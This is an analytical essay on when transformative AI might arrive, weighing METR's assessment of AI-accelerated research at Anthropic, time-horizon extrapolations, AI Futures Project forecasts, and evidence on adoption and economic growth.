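METR did not see evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, and it concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. This is some of the most direct evidence on the bottlenecks that critics of recursive improvement emphasise, because METR saw figures that no outside economist has. But it is not strong evidence, because METR says its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information arrived, and Anthropic redacted the details.

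The cost of using AI for research could become a limit. dprkay reads a chart published by OpenAI as showing that AI spending for a researcher at the company's 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August, reaching $7,500 a day, or about $1.9 million over a year of 250 working days. This is probably the price a customer would pay. If OpenAI's own cost is a tenth of that, the yearly bill is about $190,000, and three more doublings would raise it to $1.5 million per researcher. A company might well think that worthwhile, but it couldn't keep doubling the amount every five weeks. Models that need fewer tokens for the same work would help, though dprkay expects the savings to delay the problem by only a few months.

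### What Anthropic withheld

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. It had agreed to let Anthropic redact any nonpublic information, in exchange for the right to reveal that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. According to Bot Mutiny, the material METR saw but could not describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts.

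Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded the same day in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster, increasing the risks METR was worried about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stood against its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

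His argument is reasonable for details of training methods but harder to accept for summary figures, such as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues put that rate near the top of their list of things that companies could feasibly publish. They also ask how research spending is split among staff, data, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produces. With these numbers, outsiders could estimate the strength of the feedback without learning how to reproduce it.

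METR's assessment is an independent judgement of evidence that Anthropic supplied. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, and midway through the project it dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

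Anthropic's commercial interest could lead it to overstate or understate its progress. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the company was planning to sell shares to the public later in November. Investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress, but it also invites regulation and brings Anthropic closer to the limits in its own safety policy.

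### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic has been more cautious in public than in private. Its public risk report of August 2026 said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

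The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless as a measurement, but whether the factor has reached 2 matters for Anthropic's commitments. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, went further. thezvi quotes her as interpreting the evidence to mean that Anthropic had already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

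METR had also criticised an earlier risk report, from February. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could fully automate it.

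The system cards contain similar surveys. A LessWrong post by wunan cites one in which heavy users of AI reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean of more than 3. The gap suggests that a few very high answers raised the mean, which is another reason to be cautious about the average of 12 in October. But if the exaggeration has stayed roughly constant, the rise in these figures may be informative.

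According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that AI was speeding up the company's progress by a factor of at least 1.5. Outsiders get a similar figure from the same data when they allow for a jump at Mythos.

In September, Anthropic also began publishing an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index partly reflects how Claude rates its own work. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027, but this assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first 26% was.

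The index is also hard to convert into a research speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, people would finish in 74% of the time, an uplift of 1.35. Staff report a far larger uplift because AI also helps with the work that people still lead. The index could therefore rise quickly in the next year without a comparable rise in research speed, if most of the increase came from work that AI was already doing under closer direction.

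### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". The company means a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and choose the priorities. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. An AI system that needs occasional help can be very useful, but the need for supervision limits how many one researcher can manage. If each system needs half an hour of attention a day, supervising sixteen of them would fill an eight-hour day.

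OpenAI has also rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" in AI self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. In the 2025 edition of the framework, a model was High if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model can reach the next level, "Critical", by producing a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. Because the High threshold is based on help to researchers rather than the speed of progress, a model can meet it while AI progress as a whole is only slightly faster than before.

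### A test of open-ended research

Few studies have had outside experts judge complete pieces of AI research done by AI agents. In one exception, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

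This evidence is independent of the companies, but it covers only two cases, and both companies have since built stronger models. It fits METR's finding that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. An agent that can do all the engineering saves a researcher a lot of time, even if its own conclusions are not worth publishing.

### Is the feedback self-sustaining?

A doubled rate of progress does not mean that the acceleration is self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as staff and training compute. Anthropic has had plenty of growth in both, and even a weak feedback loop would amplify the effect of that growth.

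They estimate that the loop would become self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI has raised their own productivity, they calculate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Compounded over 15 points, a 9% gain per point would make research 3.6 times as productive, while a 15% gain would make it more than eight times as productive.

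Their paper came out in September, before METR's assessment, but the later polls allow a rough update. At a return of 15% a point, productivity would double every five points, and Anthropic's models now gain five points in about two months. Staff reported that their productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model of October. If that took three to four months, the return was about 7% to 10% a point, still below the threshold. If staff exaggerated by the same proportion in every poll, the error would cancel out. If they exaggerated more as they became more excited, the true return would be even lower.

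The threshold is uncertain too, and Cunningham and colleagues stress that both their data and their model are weak. They also think the return has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calibration is not fully independent of METR's work, since Cunningham works at METR and METR helped to fund the paper.

On Epoch AI's index of public models, progress sped up once, around the time reasoning models arrived, and has been fairly steady since. If the loop were self-sustaining, the rate should keep climbing. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. With data up to September 2026, it put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The increase from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's 167 in September 2026 is about 16 points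 a year.

Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that the rate of progress had not kept climbing and that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. METR's later evidence from unreleased models weakens his argument, because public scores can miss recent progress inside a company, but does not refute it. METR found one change in the rate at one company, which is consistent with Naam's claim that the rate does not keep rising.

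The index may also fail to show a continuing acceleration. dprkay suggests it may tend to produce straight lines, because people design benchmarks in response to what models can do, and developers train models in response to benchmarks. A steady rise in the index also corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, so a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, would mean time horizons were growing faster than exponentially. Anthropic's record so far shows one such increase in slope. If its next few models continue to gain about 29 points a year, the increase was probably a one-time gain from better tools. A second increase without faster growth in staff or compute would be much stronger evidence of a self-reinforcing loop.

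## What dates follow when the two mechanisms are combined?

Forecasters have to decide how compute scaling and recursive improvement work together before they can put a date on TAI. Some list the ways TAI could happen, some extend a trend, and others build models that simulate the feedback.

### Seven scenarios

Qureshi's *Pathways to short TAI timelines* sorts the possibilities by whether compute scaling hits a serious bottleneck within ten years and by how strong the feedback loops are. This gives five scenarios in which TAI arrives by 2035.

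| Scenario | Compute scaling | Recursive improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Straight Path | No serious bottleneck | Scaling is enough without a direct loop |
| Rising Tide | Serious bottleneck, such as a lack of money for compute | Indirect loops, such as revenue that buys chips, get past it |
| New Spark | Serious bottleneck that indirect loops can't fix | A moderate direct loop keeps progress at its current rate, and TAI is near enough |
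| New Engine | Serious bottleneck that indirect loops can't fix | A strong direct loop speeds progress up, so TAI can be further away |
| Dual Engine | No serious bottleneck | A direct loop adds to the gains from scaling |

In the two scenarios that rely on neither mechanism, researchers adopt a new approach to AI that leads to TAI fairly quickly.

Events so far look most like Dual Engine, because compute is still growing fast and AI has probably begun to speed up research at Anthropic. Qureshi argues that having several plausible scenarios should make people more confident in a short timeline, but does not favour any one of them.

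The five scenarios in the table are branches of one decision tree, so only one of them can happen, and adding branches does not by itself raise the total probability of TAI by 2035. Someone who gives unobstructed scaling a 30% chance of producing TAI by then still has 30% after splitting it into Straight Path and Dual Engine.

An extra route to TAI raises the chance of reaching it by 2035 only if that route could succeed where the others fail. Suppose there is a 30% chance that TAI is close enough for any route to reach it by 2035, and that, if it is, each of five routes independently has a 60% chance of getting there. Each route then has an 18% chance overall. Because all five depend on TAI being close, the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 30%, and the fifth route adds less than half a percentage point. If the five 18% chances were fully independent, the chance that at least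 one succeeds would be 63%.

Qureshi's five scenarios share this weakness, and all five would also fail if language models lacked something essential. The two scenarios with a new approach are less likely to fail for that reason, so they may add more to the total than another variation on scaling would. However, they depend on an idea that perhaps nobody has had yet.

### Many steps instead of many routes

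Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders took the opposite approach in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely* (2023). They listed ten things that would all have to happen, estimated the probability of each given that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
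| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| Problems caused by AI do not delay it | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Much of the gap between this figure and Qureshi's optimism comes from the difference in milestones. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wanted AI that could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below the cost of a person. TAI defined by capability may not need mass-produced robots or a huge expansion of chip factories. Removing those two steps raises the product to 1.4%, and removing the cost condition as well raises it to 9%.

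Multiplying the probabilities of many steps also magnifies small errors. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, while ten at 90% give 35%. The later steps are hard to estimate because the forecaster has to imagine a world where the earlier ones have succeeded. If researchers had already invented AI that learns faster than people, for example, that AI could help design the robots and cut its own running costs. Leaving out such connections can make the answer much too low, whereas Qureshi's method risks treating connected routes as separate.

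### Extrapolating time horizons

Neither list produces a date. The most popular way to get one is to extend the trend in time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures them. It pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

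Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the main points in the series.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), up from about threefold a year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute.

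Suppose an AI system could replace human programmers once it could do a task that takes a person 2,000 hours, or about a working year. Going from 12 hours to 2,000 takes 7.4 doublings. AI would reach 2,000 hours in mid-2028 if each doubling takes four months, or in mid-2030 if each takes seven. The 12-hour starting point is also uncertain, since METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours.

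| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Four months each | Seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 8.6 | late 2028 | early 2031 |
| 12 hours | 7.4 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| 66 hours | 4.9 | autumn 2027 | late 2028 |

A harder target delays the date only modestly. If automating programming required AI to complete tasks eight times as long, getting there would take three more doublings, or a year at the faster rate. Requiring a higher success rate has a similar effect. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Closing that gap would take 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, is right that a 50% success rate is too low for reliable work. But METR finds that the two horizons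 have grown at similar rates, so requiring a higher success rate only delays the date.

The shape of the curve could matter more. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in late 2027. If each took 10% longer, it would get there in mid-2029. METR sees no sign of a slowdown so far, so it prefers a plain exponential. But it notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so the data can't show where growth will level off.

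### Where the measurements run out

METR warned in May 2026, when it published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To place an upper limit on a model's ability, METR needs tasks the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take people eight hours or more.

Extrapolating from a few recent models is therefore risky. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about 5 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 12 hours two and a half months later, a doubling every two months. At that rate the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in spring 2027. But if the true figure for Claude Opus 4.6 were at the bottom of its estimated range, there would have been no progress between the two models. Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

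Relying on the long-run trend has also misled forecasters. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above what that trend implied. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this prediction already seemed much too low by March.

The tasks are another weak point. METR itself says they are cleaner than real work, and that its task times are for someone new to a project. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of human testers so small and biased, that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because coding agents became far more useful as the horizon rose. A 2,000-hour horizon on these tasks would be strong evidence that AI could automate much programming, but weaker evidence that it could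 run a research group.

### Adding automated research

Extending a trend leaves out the possibility that better AI will speed up the trend itself. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) was an early attempt to include this. Its main inputs are the training compute needed to automate all cognitive work, as in the biological anchors, and the gap between that amount and the smaller amount needed to automate 20% of it. The model then repeats four steps:

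1. Spending, chip prices and algorithms determine the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. That effective compute determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can do.
3. AI takes over those tasks, including tasks in chip and software research, while people concentrate on the rest.
4. The extra research improves chips and algorithms, and the extra output pays for more investment, so the next training run is larger.

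The full training requirement has the most influence on when AI automates everything, and the gap has the most influence on how long the change takes. Davidson's central value for the gap was four orders of magnitude, which would take four years to cross at today's tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, or two years if feedback doubled the average pace. With faster algorithmic progress, effective compute reaches the full requirement sooner, which is the main reason Crox's correction moved the model's median so far.

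The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, focuses more narrowly on AI companies. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its coding and then its research. They chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later because progress could be delayed by much more than it could be sped up.

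The group's newer model, the AI Futures Model, has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding, ending with an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In the second, AI gains research taste until it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. In the third, automated researchers improve the software until AI far exceeds people. At every stage, partial automation speeds up research, which brings the next stage closer.

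The date of the Automated Coder depends heavily on how fast the time horizon is doubling now, whether each doubling is faster than the last, and what horizon an Automated Coder would need. After that, the most important input is how much research taste AI gains each time effective compute doubles. With Lifland's December 2025 settings, better taste alone produced self-sustaining acceleration in 38% of simulations, and the median simulation took five years to go from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. Lifland's overall estimate, which included factors the model left out, was two years.

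Time horizons are an awkward basis for these forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that it is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. They subtract 1 from it, so that no speedup counts as zero, and estimate how fast the remainder doubles. If an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20 and today's uplift is 2, the remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings.

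The group's forecasts have shifted substantially as it changed its inputs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) then moved the date earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had shortened their estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, and Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% horizon he considered sufficient from three years to one.

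### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic contradicted the group's assumption that AI would help only modestly at this stage. On 10 November, five days after the assessment came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the group's most aggressive, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The new figure put AI's effect on progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

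This was a sharp reversal from the group's earlier review, which had found events moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The blog Second Thoughts had pointed out that uplift was only 17% of what the scenario predicted.

The group used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
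| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's work done at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| A "toy model" by Davidson, separate from his 2023 model | some time in 2027 |
| Growth in the labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Such AI would probably count as TAI under the capability definition. These forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

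The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them start from evidence about one company. If METR overestimated Anthropic's acceleration, or how much of it AI caused, most of the dates in the table are too early. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

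The February date depends most on METR being right. To get it, Lifland and colleagues discarded every simulation that did not match the 1.7-fold speed-up, which treats an uncertain estimate as certain. Suppose someone gave such a speed-up a 4% chance before seeing METR's report, and thinks METR would report it 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. They should now think it 25% likely, or 63% likely if the 10% were 2%. The filter also keeps only simulations with unusual settings, because the model gave a 1.7-fold speed-up so little probability. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later.

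They have not settled why their model was wrong, and describe that part of their analysis as highly preliminary. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the update but not its size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a great deal.

TAI could arrive by 2035 even if SAR arrives later than 2027. METR's *Notes* include Thomas Kwa's simplified version of the AI Futures Model, which has only eight parameters. In February 2026, it predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032, which would leave about three years before 2035. To rule out TAI by 2035, a sceptic needs evidence that the trends are much slower than they appear.

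### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam draws evidence of this kind from figures OpenAI and Google have published on how often their agents succeed at real internal tasks of different lengths. He calculates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes a generous adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates of METR-style horizons based on the capabilities index are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's, and the original *AI 2027* projection is more than 100 times too long.

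If the gap stayed constant, it would only delay the forecasts. At four months per doubling, the delay would be 20 months for a 33-fold gap and 27 months for a 100-fold gap. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* had earlier estimated that horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and found no rapid growth in the gap.

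The success rate could explain part of this disagreement. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents have roughly doubled their success rate on two- to four-hour tasks since March and improved even more on longer ones. Fitting a curve like METR's to each pair of success rates gives a rough estimate of both horizons.

| | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
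|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly increased. The agents became much better at long tasks but still failed many short ones. If the 50% horizon kept doubling every five months, it would reach 2,000 hours in late 2030. At its recent pace, the 80% horizon would take about twenty years to reach that length. To reach it by the end of 2035, the 80% horizon would have to double every eight and a half months.

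Neither projection deserves much confidence. The 80% figures are extrapolated far beyond the two success rates used to calculate them, and a 2,000-hour task is harder inside a company than on METR's suite, because METR times people who are new to the work. OpenAI also warns that staff may have changed what they ask agents to do. If they delegate harder work as the agents improve, success rates understate progress. Whether the 50% or the 80% horizon matters more depends on how easily researchers can spot a failure and try again. A 50% success rate is very useful if a program can check the result, but much less useful if a person has to.

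OpenAI's other figures suggest a smaller speed-up than Anthropic's. The company asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team. If 60% of a team with agents does as much as the whole team without them, the agents make people about 1.7 times as productive, far below the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. OpenAI's internal version of the capabilities index shows the best models improving by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. If AI were about to take over research across the industry, OpenAI's figures should soon show a larger acceleration too.

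METR has since tried to measure more of what research requires. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new test suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that growth remained exponential on some tasks, but that models were weaker where the work called for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

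This result counts against the earliest forecasts. In the simulations behind the February 2027 date, AI had typically reached the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. A median researcher at METR could presumably design at least one useful evaluation. Anthropic's internal models are better than the public ones METR tested, so they might also do better at this task. METR could find out by giving them the same assignment.

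## Could slow adoption or a deliberate slowdown push it past 2035?

The forecasts in the last section are for when a capable system will exist inside an AI company, and most of them assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If TAI means AI that has already set off a transformation, the speed of adoption matters a great deal, because businesses and public institutions would have to change how they work before the end of 2035. If TAI only has to be capable of setting off a transformation, slow adoption would delay it mainly by reducing the revenue that pays for compute. A halt to training would delay TAI under either definition.

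### Why new technologies take decades to spread

The best-known argument for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to spread much as electricity and the internet did, in stages that move at different speeds. A review on the website Jotwell illustrates the stages with legal research. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a tool for lawyers is innovation, and getting law firms in general to rely on it is diffusion. In slides for a talk of the same title, Narayanan says the transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

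Electricity is the classic example of slow adoption. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories saw no large productivity gains from electricity until the 1920s, as the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

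Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system has to test it, retrain staff and settle who is liable for errors, and a better model speeds up little of this. They also argue that slow adoption can hold back capability. Makers of self-driving cars needed years on real roads to find rare failures, and regulators allowed more driving only as the safety record improved. If AI has to learn many jobs this way, slow adoption could push transformative AI past 2035 even if it is defined by capability.

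oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that gradual effects would not show that AI is the same kind of thing as earlier technologies. This seems right. Electricity could not redesign a factory, whereas AI that can do a whole office job could also do much of the reorganising. A firm could take it on much as it takes on a contractor. But the firm would still need permission from regulators and trust from its customers.

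*is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting something like AGI to emerge gradually over the next few decades. If so, he and Qureshi disagree more about how fast AI will get there than about whether it will. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that such disputes come more from different beliefs about how technology changes history than from technical facts about AI. We can't determine from technical facts whether AI will spread like electricity, but adoption data can help.

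Surveys of AI researchers are less informative about adoption delays than they seem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* links the late dates for full automation of labour to the need for economic deployment. However, the survey asked respondents to ignore adoption and judge only whether automation would be feasible, so their late dates cannot simply be forecasts of slow adoption.

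### What firms have done so far

More firms use AI each year, but few can point to large effects. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

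The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached $105 billion in August 2026, less than a tenth of 1% of the world economy. Customers presumably get more value than they pay for, but even if the benefit were ten times the revenue, it would be under 1% of world output.

Software development should show AI's effects early, because programmers adopted it quickly and can release their work online. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

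These figures are consistent with writing code being about 36% of the work behind a release. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and the rest stayed the same, there would be 1.3 times as many releases, and even instant coding would give only 1.56 times as many. The other tasks might include testing, design and deciding what to build. The lack of extra downloads suggests a further limit, because users have only so much attention and the additional software may be less useful.

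AI may already be affecting hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is a substantial effect on one group, but far smaller than the effect of an industrial revolution.

All these data describe AI that still needs a lot of supervision. They are good evidence that current systems will take years to change the economy, but weaker evidence about systems that could do whole jobs.

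### Explosive or modest growth

Economists disagree widely about how much such systems would raise growth. Ege Erdil doubts that a software explosion would last long but is much more open to an economic one. He and Tamay Besiroglu argued in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) that AI able to replace most human labour could plausibly raise world growth to 30% a year, about ten times its recent rate.

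They start from the fact that an economy can build more machines but cannot quickly produce more workers. AI would remove that limit. Suppose the hardware for one AI worker costs $50,000, and the worker earns $50,000 a year after running costs. If its owners spend half the earnings on more hardware, the AI workforce grows by 50% a year. Twice as many workers with twice as many buildings and machines can produce about twice as much, and owners can use part of that output to buy still more AI. Some of the new workers can also do research that makes all the others more productive.

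Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks. They gave roughly even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century, and thought nobody should yet be highly confident of it.

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, reached a very different figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI would affect about 20% of tasks, and that firms would find it profitable to use on about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Multiplying by an average cost saving of 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade.

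Acemoglu's inputs come from studies of much weaker models, so his estimate is weak evidence about TAI. But even more generous inputs don't produce explosive growth. If firms used AI on 40% of tasks and saved 30% on each, the gain would be 12% over ten years, or about 1.1% a year. The method counts savings on existing tasks and leaves out the feedback in which AI workers generate the money to fund more AI workers. It is reasonable only if AI helps people without replacing them.

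Charles Jones, whose growth model appeared earlier, expects growth to accelerate slowly even when he includes automation of both production and research. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), he and Christopher Tonetti fitted a model to the history of automation in the United States. They project that the acceleration will make output only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher by 2060. They attribute the slow gains to what they call weak links, which amount to Amdahl's limit applied to the whole economy.

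Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and machines become unlimited at tasks that make up half of the economy. If people stay in their current jobs, output can at most double, which is growth of 8% a year over nine years. Growth of 29% a year, close to the explosive rate, would raise output tenfold over the same period. For that, machines would have to do tasks that make up 90% of the economy. If displaced workers can all move to the remaining tasks, the required share falls to about 68%. Either share is very high for 2035, considering how little firms have changed so far.

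These economists therefore disagree mainly about whether there will still be many tasks that AI can't do. Erdil and Besiroglu consider AI that can do nearly everything, which would leave few weak links. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from past automation, which always left many tasks to people. We can't tell from either model which kind of AI will exist in 2035.

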